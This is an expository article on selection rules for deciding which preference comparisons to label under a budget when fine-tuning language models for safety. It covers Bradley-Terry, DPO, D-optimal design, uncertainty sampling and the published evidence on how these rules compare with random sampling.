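# Choosing which preference comparisons to label under a fixed budget for safety fine-tuning

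## Preference comparisons, labelling budgets and safety training

Safety fine-tuning trains an already capable language model to refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Much of this training uses comparisons, in which a person, or a second model standing in for one, reads a prompt with two candidate responses and marks which is better or safer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the statistics behind the method, points out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

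A model can easily generate thousands of response pairs, but labelling them takes a person's time. A developer with 100,000 unlabelled pairs and money for 5,000 labels has to decide which 5,000 to label. The unlabelled pairs are the pool, the money or number of labels available is the labelling budget, and the procedure for choosing pairs from the pool is the selection rule. The simplest rule is random sampling, which gives every pair the same chance of being chosen. A more complex rule is worth using only if it does better than random sampling.

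### One pair, from prompt to label

Suppose a user writes that the neighbour's dog barks all night and asks what would make it ill. The developer has the current model answer twice. Response A declines to help hurt the animal and explains how to file a noise complaint. Response B names a household substance and a dose. A labeller marks A as safer. The prompt, the two responses and the labeller's choice make up one preference comparison.

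Preference datasets differ in who writes the prompts and what the labellers do. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke a model into harmful behaviour in open-ended conversations. At each turn the worker saw two responses and picked the more harmful one, so training should favour the other. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons, and the first round of collection produced 42,000 comparisons about harm. For *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a team at Peking University had language models write more than three quarters of the prompts. A model then answered each prompt once at its default settings and ten more times with more randomness, and the team kept good-quality responses that did not resemble each other. More than 28 annotators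 and an AI labeller jointly judged the safety of each response and compared the pairs. The finished dataset contains 166,800 preferences.

### The Bradley-Terry model

A label carries one bit of information: A or B. To train on it, a developer needs some account of how labels arise, and the usual account is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It assigns each response a hidden score, its reward $r$, and makes the chance that a labeller prefers A depend only on the difference between the two scores:

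$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When the reward gap $r_A - r_B$ is zero, the probability that the labeller prefers A is one half. A gap of 0.2 gives $1/(1+e^{-0.2}) \approx 0.55$, and a gap of 3 gives $1/(1+e^{-3}) \approx 0.95$. A single label therefore has about a 45% chance of favouring the lower-scoring response when the gap is 0.2, and about a 5% chance when the gap is 3. The first pair is hard and the second is easy, although researchers measure difficulty in several competing ways.

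The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change its result. Liu and colleagues describe this as a limit on what comparisons can identify. This matters for safety because a comparison between two harmful answers ranks them without showing that both are harmful. Ji and colleagues collected a separate safe-or-unsafe judgement for every response, and one use of those judgements is to identify such cases.

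The formula is also an assumption about people, and Bai and colleagues tested how well it held. They grouped comparisons by a trained model's predicted score gap, then checked how often the model ordered them correctly. When the training data covered only helpfulness, accuracy followed the predicted curve very closely. When the data mixed helpfulness and harmlessness, the model was slightly under-confident, as it was right somewhat more often than its score gaps implied.

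### Fitting a reward model

A reward model is typically a language model whose final layer, the part that predicts the next word, has given way to one that outputs a single number. Write $y_w$ for the preferred response to prompt $x$ and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The developer adjusts the reward model's parameters $\phi$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

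where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the set of labelled comparisons $\mathcal{D}$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again: the loss is small when the model assigns high probability to the labels that people actually gave.

For the pair about the dog, the loss is $-\log 0.55 \approx 0.60$ if the reward model currently scores A above B by 0.2, about 0.05 if A is ahead by 3, and about 3.05 if A is behind by 3. A training step raises A's score relative to B's, with a strength proportional to one minus the probability the model assigns to the label. This difference is 0.45, 0.05 and 0.95 in the three cases. Training on a pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore changes the model very little, whatever the label cost.

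Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model to train the language model. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring responses more probable, subject to a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on.

### Direct preference optimization

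Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the separate reward model. Their starting point is the same objective, reward minus a drift penalty of strength $\beta$. For any reward function $r$, the language model that does best on this objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right)$$

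Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains for each response is a quantity called the implicit reward:

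$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The DPO loss puts it where the reward model's score stood before:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

As before, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected responses, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labelled comparisons, $|\mathcal{D}|$ is their number and $\sigma$ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the language model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to response $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, usually the model from before preference training. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close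 to the reference.

The implicit reward is positive for a response that training has made more probable and negative for one it has made less probable. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of response A and halved that of B. The implicit rewards are about $+0.07$ and $-0.07$, the gap is 0.14, and the implied chance that a labeller prefers A is 0.53. As with a reward model, a comparison gets more weight in the gradient the more the current gap conflicts with the label.

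Training normally begins with $\pi_\theta$ equal to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so every implicit reward starts at zero and every pair has the same gap. The implicit reward therefore cannot separate easy pairs from hard ones until some training has happened.

### The budget problem

Let the pool contain $n$ pairs. The developer picks a set $S$ of at most $k$ of them, pays for those labels and trains a model with parameters $\theta_S$ on the result. With $U$ as the measure of how good the trained model is, the problem is

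$$\max_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,n\},\;|S|\le k}\ \mathbb{E}\left[U(\theta_S)\right]$$

The expectation is needed because nobody knows the labels before buying them, and because labels and training both involve chance. If pair $i$ costs $c_i$ to label, a limit on total spending, $\sum_{i\in S} c_i \le B$, replaces the limit on the number of pairs. The developer may also buy labels in rounds and use the early ones to guide later choices. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) treats preference collection this way, as active learning, in which an algorithm picks the examples to label.

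Testing every possible set of comparisons is infeasible. A pool of 10,000 pairs contains more than $10^{1400}$ different sets of 1,000, and testing each one requires buying its labels and training a model. Every practical selection rule therefore replaces $U$ with something computable in advance, such as an estimate of how much information a label would provide.

Choosing comparisons to optimize a substitute for the safety goal can go wrong. *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses nearly the same labelling problem, but aims to reduce the error in the model's estimated log odds that one response beats the other. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper proves that the guaranteed error shrinks roughly as $d/\sqrt{k}$, where $d$ is the number of features in the model and $k$ is the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many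 labels. Accurate log odds are useful, but a developer working on safety wants to know how often the trained model gives harmful answers to prompts it has not seen, and how often it refuses harmless requests that look harmful.

Even measurements on the trained model can mislead. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained small models for harmlessness with another model as judge. With a weak judge, some of the trained models beat their starting point in over 90% of the judge's comparisons, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10%. A selection rule scored only on the judge's comparisons would have looked successful.

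### Prompts, responses and labellers

To select a comparison for labelling, the developer has to choose a prompt, two responses to it and somebody to compare them. Published methods often address only some of these choices. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* concentrates on prompts, which most earlier methods drew uniformly at random. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) concentrates on which responses to pair. Eight responses to one prompt make 28 possible pairs, and different pairs can teach the model different things. For the question about the dog, comparing a refusal with a poisoning recipe teaches the model to refuse, whereas comparing a curt refusal with a considerate one teaches it how to refuse.

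Labellers also differ in reliability. A common extension of the Bradley-Terry model, which Liu and colleagues review, multiplies the reward gap by a reliability number for each labeller. With a true gap of 1, a labeller whose reliability is 2 picks the better response 88% of the time, while one whose reliability is 0.5 does so 62% of the time. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) therefore chooses the conversation and the labeller together.

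Changing several of these decisions at once makes experiments hard to interpret. Oh and colleagues tested an active rule that first ranks prompts by how uncertain the model is about its answer, then picks response pairs by their implicit reward gap. They used the same judge for this rule and for random sampling, so a difference between the two could come from the prompts, the pairs, or both.

### Selecting before labelling, filtering afterwards

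Selecting means choosing pairs before anyone has labelled them, while filtering means discarding comparisons after paying for the labels. They look alike in a paper's results because both produce a smaller training set, but their costs differ. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on general-purpose reward models, a labelled pair cost an estimated \$0.10 to \$0.70. At the upper price, labelling 10,000 pairs costs \$7,000. A developer who then discards half of them saves only on computing, whereas one who selects 5,000 pairs beforehand spends \$3,500 on labels.

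Bai and colleagues filtered in this sense. Their workers recorded how strongly they preferred one response, and the team dropped every comparison with the weakest available preference. This may well have made the data cleaner, but the team could identify those comparisons only after workers had labelled them. Kveton and colleagues treat the two situations separately. In their online setting, the labels are unknown and human labour is the scarce resource, while in their offline setting the labels already exist and the limit is computing power.

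Much of the evidence on easy and hard pairs comes from filtering. It applies to the budget problem only if the developer can estimate difficulty without the label, which is sometimes possible. For example, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, rank unlabelled pairs by the size of the implicit reward gap, which requires only the probabilities that two models assign to the two responses.

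The size of the gap alone gives less information than a filter has, because a filter also uses the label. Suppose the current model scores the poisoning recipe 3 points *above* the refusal. Before the pair is labelled, the developer sees only a gap of size 3, which looks like an easy pair, so a rule that selects small gaps for labelling would skip it. Once the label arrives, the gap between the preferred and rejected response is $-3$, which a filter can use to detect that the model has this pair badly wrong.

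### Why safety labels are expensive

The Skywork figures are for general preferences, where one judgement took between ten seconds and five minutes. Safety judgements often need more knowledge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls expert annotation "non-negotiable" for safety-critical evaluation, such as checking medical advice, but rates experts as slower and more expensive than crowdworkers. It also says that crowdsourcing is often the only feasible way to collect preferences in bulk. Trained teams fall between experts and crowdworkers. For *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), 20 to 30 long-term annotators labelled harmful content, with several stages of auditing and daily spot checks that add to the cost.

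Disagreement between annotators can waste part of a labelling budget. In the first two weeks of labelling for *BeaverTails* (2023), a predecessor of PKU-SafeRLHF, crowdworkers judged safety and ranked the responses in a single pass. They disagreed so much about what was harmless that a large portion of the rankings was unusable.

Labelling safety data can also expose annotators to distressing material. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a general dataset, removed potentially unsafe prompts and responses before labelling began, but a safety dataset consists largely of such material. There is little direct evidence on how this affects preference labellers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on people who attack models for a living, though it cites one study in which red-teamers, content moderators and data labellers faced similar psychological strain.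 Content moderators are better studied. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of them at one company. Those who saw distressing content daily scored 4.7 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less than monthly. Moderators also see images and video, and a survey cannot establish cause, so the size of the effect on people who read text is uncertain. Because of the risk, Bai and colleagues warned their workers and frequently invited them to switch to the helpfulness task.

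Finally, safety labels go out of date. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) explain that guidelines change as models gain abilities and users change their behaviour, so old labels reflect a policy that no longer applies. Labelling instructions can also be incomplete from the start. In one of their experiments, some annotators ranking responses to self-harm requests favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users in other countries. Fixing such errors often requires relabelling or collecting new data, so a developer who spends the whole budget on the first round has nothing left for corrections.

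## Choosing comparisons by how much their labels should teach

When a developer buys labels in rounds, the usual procedure starts with a small random batch of labelled pairs and then repeats four steps:

1. Train a model on all the labels bought so far.
2. Use that model to score the unlabelled pairs in the pool.
3. Buy labels for the highest-scoring batch.
4. Add the new comparisons to the training set and return to step 1, until the budget runs out.

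In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) ran this loop with a reward model. Each round began with 500 random prompts. Each prompt had ten responses, which make 45 pairs, so there were 22,500 possible comparisons. They scored 20,000 of these and obtained labels for between 125 and 1,000, depending on the experiment. Retraining on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes because the reward model was a small network that took embeddings as input, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text.

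*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) trained the language model itself in each round. The latest version of the model wrote three new answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the team obtained labels for 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs. Writing new answers takes computing time, but it means the labels concern what the model writes now rather than what it wrote several rounds ago.

Most of the research concerns step 2, the score.

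### The information in one comparison

A good score is high for a pair whose label would reveal a lot about the reward function. If the reward is linear, the Fisher information measures this exactly.

Suppose that $d$ numbers, the features $f(x,y)$, describe each response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $r(x,y) = w^\top f(x,y)$. The developer wants to learn the weights $w$. For responses A and B, let $z = f(x,y_A) - f(x,y_B)$ be the feature difference. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability that the labeller prefers A as $p = \sigma(w^\top z)$. Let $h$ be 1 if the labeller picks A and 0 otherwise. The log-probability of the label is

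$$\ell(w) = h\log p + (1-h)\log(1-p)$$

and its first and second derivatives with respect to the weights are

$$\nabla \ell = (h-p)\,z, \qquad \nabla^2 \ell = -\,p(1-p)\,zz^\top$$

The second derivative measures how sharply the log-probability curves as the weights change. Sharp curvature means that the label rules out many alternative weights. Reversing the sign gives the Fisher information of the comparison:

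$$\mathcal{I} = p(1-p)\,zz^\top$$

Here $zz^\top$ is the outer product, a $d \times d$ table whose entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is $z_j z_k$. The formula doesn't contain the label $h$, so a developer can calculate the information before paying for the label. The probability $p$ depends on the unknown weights, so in practice the developer uses the current model's estimate $\hat p$. Information from separate labels adds up, and with many labels the inverse of the total approximates the covariance matrix of the errors in the estimated weights.

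The factor $p(1-p)$ gives more weight to hard pairs. It equals 0.2475 at $p = 0.55$ and 0.0475 at $p = 0.95$, so if the feature differences are the same, it takes about five labels on the easy pair to match one on the hard pair. Shen and colleagues give the example of a chess champion playing a beginner, where we learn little from the result about how good either player is.

The feature difference also matters, and it can easily outweigh $p(1-p)$. In the example of the neighbour's dog, suppose there are two features, each with a weight of 1. If two refusals differ by a single word, so that $z = (0.02, 0.01)$, the reward gap is 0.03, $p$ is about 0.51 and $p(1-p)$ is almost at its maximum of 0.25. But the sum of the diagonal entries of the information matrix is only $0.25 \times (0.02^2 + 0.01^2) \approx 0.0001$. If a refusal and a poisoning recipe differ by $z = (2, 1)$, the gap is 3 and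 $p(1-p)$ falls to about 0.045, yet the sum is $0.045 \times (2^2 + 1^2) \approx 0.23$. The label for the two refusals therefore provides almost no information, even though it is harder to predict.

When responses differ in only one feature, a label is most informative if the gap between them is moderate. With a weight of 1, the information from a gap of $g$ is $g^2 p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that labellers choose the better response. This is about 0.01 at a gap of 0.2, peaks at about 0.44 near a gap of 2.4, where $p$ is 92%, and falls to about 0.09 at a gap of 6. With several features, differences can cancel, so a pair can have large feature differences but a small overall gap. For example, one answer might refuse rudely, while the other is considerate but reveals slightly too much about household poisons. A label on that pair shows how labellers weigh courtesy against caution,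 which neither of the earlier pairs could show.

### From single pairs to batches

Choosing the pairs with the highest individual scores can fill a batch with near-duplicates. Suppose two nearly identical pairs have $z = (1, 0)$, a third has $z = (0, 0.8)$, and $p = 0.5$ for all three. Each of the first two pairs adds 0.25 to the developer's information about the first weight, and the third adds 0.16 to the information about the second. A developer with a budget for two labels who ranks the pairs separately buys labels for the two near-duplicates and learns nothing about the second weight.

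D-optimal design, a method from classical statistics, scores the batch as a whole. It chooses the set $S$ of at most $b$ pairs that maximizes the determinant of the summed information:

$$\max_{|S|\le b}\ \det\left(\sum_{i\in S}\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\,z_i z_i^\top\right)$$

The determinant is zero for the two copies, because their information all lies along one direction. For one copy and the third pair it is $0.25 \times 0.16 = 0.04$, so D-optimal design selects those two. A larger determinant means that the weights still plausible after labelling occupy a smaller volume. In early rounds there may be fewer labels than weights, which would make every determinant zero, so a Bayesian version adds a small constant to the diagonal. A "past-aware" version also adds the information from labels already collected, so that a new batch doesn't repeat an old one.

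The determinant treats all directions equally. Halving the variance of the weight on courtesy doubles the determinant, and so does halving the variance of the weight on dangerous detail. A developer who cares more about dangerous detail has to prioritize it in some other way, for example by restricting the pool of comparisons.

Finding the best batch exactly is infeasible for a large pool. Shen and colleagues approximate it by starting with every pair included, calculating how fast the determinant would change if each pair counted for slightly less, and keeping the pairs with the largest effect. This is fast but protects less well against duplicates. Many copies of the same pair lower one another's scores, because the pool already covers that direction well. But two copies in an otherwise rare direction can both score highly and enter the same batch. A slower greedy method avoids this by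 adding one pair at a time and recalculating the scores after each choice.

### Features for a neural network

The last layer of a neural reward model is usually linear, even though the model as a whole is not. The earlier layers turn a prompt and response into a list of numbers, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of them. Shen and colleagues treat that list as the features and apply D-optimal design to the last layer alone, then retrain every layer once they have the labels. Their network had 64 units in each hidden layer, so the information matrix was only $64 \times 64$.

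DPO has no separate reward model. Kveton and colleagues handled this by applying D-optimal design to a linear approximation of the DPO objective. Lin and colleagues instead use the gradient of the implicit reward, which records how a small change to each parameter of the language model would change the reward of a response. For a linear reward, the gradient with respect to the weights is exactly the feature list, so gradients are a natural generalization of features. Write $g$ for the difference between the gradients of the two responses. The score is

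$$s = \sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g}$$

where $V$ is the sum of $gg^\top$ over the pairs selected so far. A pair scores highly if its label could change the model in a direction that earlier labels have not covered. Lin and colleagues update $V$ after every choice within a batch, which lowers the scores of near-duplicates. Unlike the D-optimal score, this one contains no $p(1-p)$ factor. If two pairs have the same gradient difference, the rule scores them equally even if one is a toss-up and the other is obvious.

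A full gradient has one entry per model parameter. Lin and colleagues therefore compute gradients only for a small set of added weights, 1–2% of the model's size, and compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection. Using more numbers brought no further gain in their tests. They also scale every gradient to the same size, because raw gradient size varies with response length. The paper explains this bias in two places but gives opposite directions for it. The rule requires a forward and a backward pass through the language model for every candidate, while random sampling requires neither.

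The paper derives the score from a bound on the error in the estimated reward gap. The proof of this bound covers very wide, fully connected networks and assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. One of the two results the proof relies on has no general proof for transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

### Scores from predicted uncertainty

A cheaper approach ignores the features and asks only how sure the model is. Uncertainty sampling buys the pairs whose predicted probability $\hat p$ is closest to 0.5. (Some rules for DPO apply a similar idea to prompts, choosing those with high-entropy answers, and others seek large predicted gaps.)

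A rule from finance turns out to be uncertainty sampling in another form. Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF*, start from the fact that a DPO update can take two sizes, depending on which response the labeller picks. If the model gives A a probability of $\hat p$, the update is proportional to $1-\hat p$ when A wins and to $\hat p$ when B wins. An unlikely label causes a large update, so a pair containing gibberish could have a high average update for the wrong reason. The team therefore divides the average by the standard deviation, as an investor would divide expected return by risk. Assuming that both labels are equally likely, their formula simplifies to

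$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|1-2\hat p|}$$

which is 10 at $\hat p = 0.55$ and about 1.1 at $\hat p = 0.95$. A second variant uses the model's own probabilities for the two labels, and simplifies to $2\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}\,/\,|1-2\hat p|$. Both scores fall steadily as $\hat p$ moves away from 0.5, so they rank any set of pairs in the same order. Belakaria and colleagues observed that the variants performed similarly and suggested that the model's probabilities may add little. The algebra gives a simpler explanation: with the same model and the same candidates, the two variants buy the same labels.

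The size of the feature difference cancels in the simplification, which makes the score quick to compute but gives two nearly identical refusals one of the highest scores in the pool. The score also cannot guide the choice of the first batch, because every implicit reward starts at zero.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* looks for near-ties while accounting for the uncertainty in each estimated gap. The goal is to predict the preferred response correctly in every pair, which requires only the sign of the gap. Suppose the model estimates one gap as 2, give or take 1, and another as 0.1, give or take 0.4. The first estimate is less precise, but its interval runs from 1 to 3, so the sign is settled. The second interval runs from −0.3 to 0.5, so the sign is still uncertain. Methods that reduce the widest interval would choose the first pair for labeling. The paper's greedy rule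 scores each pair by subtracting the absolute estimated gap from the half-width of the interval, then chooses the pair with the higher score. The first pair scores $1 - 2 = -1$ and the second scores $0.4 - 0.1 = 0.3$, so the rule chooses the second.

In principle, the greedy rule can need far fewer labels. Suppose there are $d$ pairs, and labeling one gives no information about the others. The true gap is 1 for every pair except one, where it is $\epsilon$. A method that shrinks the widest interval labels the pairs nearly in turn, so every pair gets as many labels as the hardest one requires, and the total is on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$. The greedy rule needs on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the totals are 10,000 and 200 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms.

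For a more elaborate algorithm, the paper proves an instance-dependent guarantee, meaning that the number of labels depends on the pool at hand and not on the worst possible pool. Its main term is proportional to

$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda}\max_{z}\frac{z^\top H_\lambda^{-1} z}{(w^\top z)^2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of labels that each pair receives and $H_\lambda$ is the average information per label under that allocation. The numerator measures the remaining uncertainty about a gap and the denominator is the gap squared, so pairs with small gaps and poorly known features determine the cost. The paper also proves that no method can reduce this term by more than a constant factor, which depends on the largest gap in the pool. The theory lets a developer buy many independent labels for the same pair, and the $1/\epsilon^2$ labels in the example above go mostly to a single near-tie. Whether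 knowing the winner of that near-tie would make the trained model noticeably safer is a separate matter.

An older Bayesian method, BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), tries to distinguish pairs that get a prediction of 0.5 because the model has learned too little from pairs whose responses really are about equally good. The developer trains several models on the same labels and scores each pair by the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. If two models both predict 0.5, their predictions agree and the score is $1 - 1 = 0$ bits. If one predicts 0.05 and the other 0.95, the average is still 0.5, but the score is $1 - 0.29 = 0.71$ bits.

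Gleave and Irving tried using BALD for preferences early on and found no benefit over random sampling. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, attributed this partly to redundant batches. BALD assumes that the model learns from each label before choosing the next pair, but annotators work in parallel and a developer has to buy many labels at once. Their rule, BAL-PM, adds a second term that gives higher scores to prompts unlike those already chosen, and updates it after each choice within the batch. To reduce computation, they trained small networks on top of a frozen language model instead of training several language models.

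### Reported savings

| Rule | Computation for each candidate pair | Data and source of labels | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer D-optimal design (Shen and colleagues) | Embeddings and a small network | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data; labels from a reward model | Best learning curves among eight methods; no percentage |
| ActiveDPO (Lin and colleagues) | Forward and backward passes through the language model | Reddit summaries and long-form answers; labels from a reward model | Higher average reward than random sampling and two other rules; no percentage |
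| Sharpe ratio (Belakaria and colleagues) | Forward passes through the trained and reference models | Anthropic's data and Reddit discussions; existing labels | Win rate up to 5% higher than standard DPO |
| Greedy near-tie rule (*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*) | Embeddings and a confidence interval | Anthropic's data; existing labels | Higher accuracy than five other rules; no percentage |
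| BAL-PM (Melo and colleagues) | Embeddings and several small networks | Reddit summaries; human labels | 33% and 68% fewer labels than random sampling |

Only BAL-PM has a reported percentage of labels saved. A 33% saving means buying about 16,000 labels where random sampling would need 24,000. The 68% figure is for predicting preferences about news summaries after training only on labels from Reddit posts, so it measures how well the labels transferred to a new kind of text. Both figures are for a model that predicts preferences, and neither shows that a language model trained on those preferences would behave better.

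Shen and colleagues provide the evidence most relevant to safety. In tests on harmlessness data with three language models and five random seeds, reward models trained using either D-optimal variant ranked responses better than those trained using other selection methods, and their results varied less from run to run. They also picked better answers from sets of 500. Gains grew when a comparison could involve answers to two different prompts, particularly for uncertainty sampling. Using such comparisons requires assuming that one reward scale covers all prompts. They also don't fit standard DPO, where the prompt-dependent constant cancels only if both responses answer the same prompt.

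The results for ActiveDPO are harder to interpret. The same reward model supplied the training labels and graded the final answers, so a rule could score higher by choosing labels that trained the language model to match that grader's quirks. One competing rule also kept its original responses while ActiveDPO used new ones each round, so the two differed in more than selection. The comparison with random sampling doesn't have this second problem. Belakaria and colleagues compared their rule only with standard DPO. They labeled 64 of every 384 candidates, up to 28,672 labels in total, and used GPT-4o to judge the results without separating harmlessness from helpfulness.

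The *Towards Optimality* experiments used a linear reward on top of a frozen model. D-optimal design did well early and then improved slowly, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up. The greedy rule led throughout. Its advantage over D-optimal design was smaller when the reward models chose the best of eight answers, and some confidence intervals in that test included zero. None of the five papers measured how often a trained model gave harmful answers or refused harmless requests.

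### Where the scores break down

A model trained on a few hundred labels can misjudge which pairs are easy. For example, it may confidently score the poisoning recipe above the refusal, and the rule then skips the labels that would correct it. One precaution is to choose the first labels without using the model's predictions. In a synthetic test with 15 features, *Towards Optimality* chose the first 75 labels this way.

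More labels won't help if the features are poor. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on informative embeddings. Two answers about medication might differ only in the dose, one safe and the other lethal. If their embeddings are nearly identical, the feature difference is close to zero and the rule is unlikely to select the pair for labeling. The best pairs can also depend on the model. Lin and colleagues trained two versions of a small model on different data, then gave both the same three sets of preference comparisons. The set that worked best for one version worked worst for the other, so labels chosen for one model may not suit its successor.

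Overconfidence distorts the scores even when the model usually picks the right response. Suppose it predicts a 0.99 chance that a labeller will prefer one response, but only 80% of labellers would. The estimated factor is $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$ and the true one is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$, so the rule undervalues the pair about sixteenfold. If a model exaggerates every gap by the same proportion, uncertainty sampling still chooses the same pairs, because the order of the gaps stays the same. D-optimal design is affected, because it weighs $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ against the feature difference. Overconfidence about a single type of harm affects both methods, because it lowers the ranking of all pairs of that type. Training several models helps only if they make different mistakes, and models trained on the same labels may make the same ones.

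Focusing on uncertain pairs can also leave too few labels for the rest of the pool. *Towards Optimality* built a synthetic pool of 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, where the hard pairs shared nearly all their features. Uncertainty sampling kept choosing hard pairs to label and left the model uncertain about many of the easy ones. It did much worse than random sampling on the paper's measure, the share of pairs whose winner the model could predict with confidence.

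Smaller batches reduce redundancy because the model learns from one batch before the next is chosen. Shen and colleagues found that both D-optimal variants did better with smaller batches, though the other rules showed no clear trend. Smaller batches also cause more delay, because annotators have to wait while the model retrains between rounds. Collecting 5,000 labels takes five rounds with batches of 1,000 and forty with batches of 125.

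The formula $p(1-p)$ also takes for granted that labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model and are equally reliable on every pair. Suppose instead that a labeller records the wrong answer with probability $e$. The chance of a label for A becomes $q = e + (1-2e)p$, and the factor in front of $zz^\top$ changes from $p(1-p)$ to

$$\frac{(1-2e)^2\,p^2(1-p)^2}{q(1-q)}$$

If labellers make no errors, a hard pair at $p = 0.55$ is about five times as informative as an easy pair at $p = 0.95$. If they make no errors on the easy pair but have a 40% error rate on the hard one, the factor is 0.0475 for the easy pair and about 0.01 for the hard one, so the easy pair is almost five times as informative. A rule that assumes equal reliability would still select the hard pair.

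Pairs on which people are evenly split are a particular problem for the near-tie rule, whose theory excludes exact ties. If experts disagree about whether an answer on drug interactions is too detailed, the estimated gap may stay near zero however many labels the developer buys. The rule then keeps selecting that pair after it has settled the others. Melo and colleagues cite agreement rates of only 60% to 75% among human labellers, and Lin and colleagues expect selection rules to perform alike on very noisy data. The two experiments that used a reward model as the labeller couldn't test this properly, because a single model doesn't reproduce disagreements between human annotators.

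## Tests of selection rules against random sampling

Most selection rules beat random sampling in the papers that introduce them. Two larger comparisons from 2026 reached opposite conclusions. Oh and colleagues used about 10,000 labels per training run and found that an active rule had no consistent advantage over random sampling. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, 5,000 to 10,000 selected comparisons did better than 60,000 random ones.

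### Uncertain prompts, clear pairs

The rule that Oh and colleagues tested comes from Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. It has two steps. The first estimates the entropy of the model's answers to each prompt $x$ from $M$ sampled answers:

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log \pi_\theta\big(y^{(m)}\mid x\big)$$

Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many different answers. It also tends to be higher for prompts that call for long answers, because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its words or word fragments. The developer keeps the prompts with the highest entropy. In the second step, the developer buys labels for the pairs with the largest implicit reward gap, $|\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)|$, which are the pairs where the model's implicit reward most strongly favors one answer over the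 other.

The second step reverses uncertainty sampling by selecting pairs with large gaps rather than near-ties. Muldrew and colleagues wanted to find pairs that the model confidently misranks, since these cause the largest DPO updates. But a pair with a large gap causes almost no update if the model has ranked it correctly, so these pairs produce larger updates on average than near-ties only if the model misranks more than half of them. They expected frequent errors early in training, and the rule did find many confident mistakes in their experiments.

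They trained two models with about 800 million parameters each, one to continue film reviews positively and one to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the results, and they repeated each experiment with nine random seeds. After 128 labels, the rules were indistinguishable from random sampling, as expected when every implicit reward starts at zero. After 256 labels on film reviews, the model trained on pairs selected by gap alone beat the starting model in 82% of comparisons, against 76% for random sampling. After 768 labels, the figures were 90% and 88%. Adding the entropy step did not consistently help, so they recommended using the gap alone.

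Later comparisons don't always use the same rule. *CoAct* (2026) includes a baseline credited to Muldrew and colleagues that selects the pairs with the *smallest* gaps, so that baseline's results are not evidence for or against the original rule.

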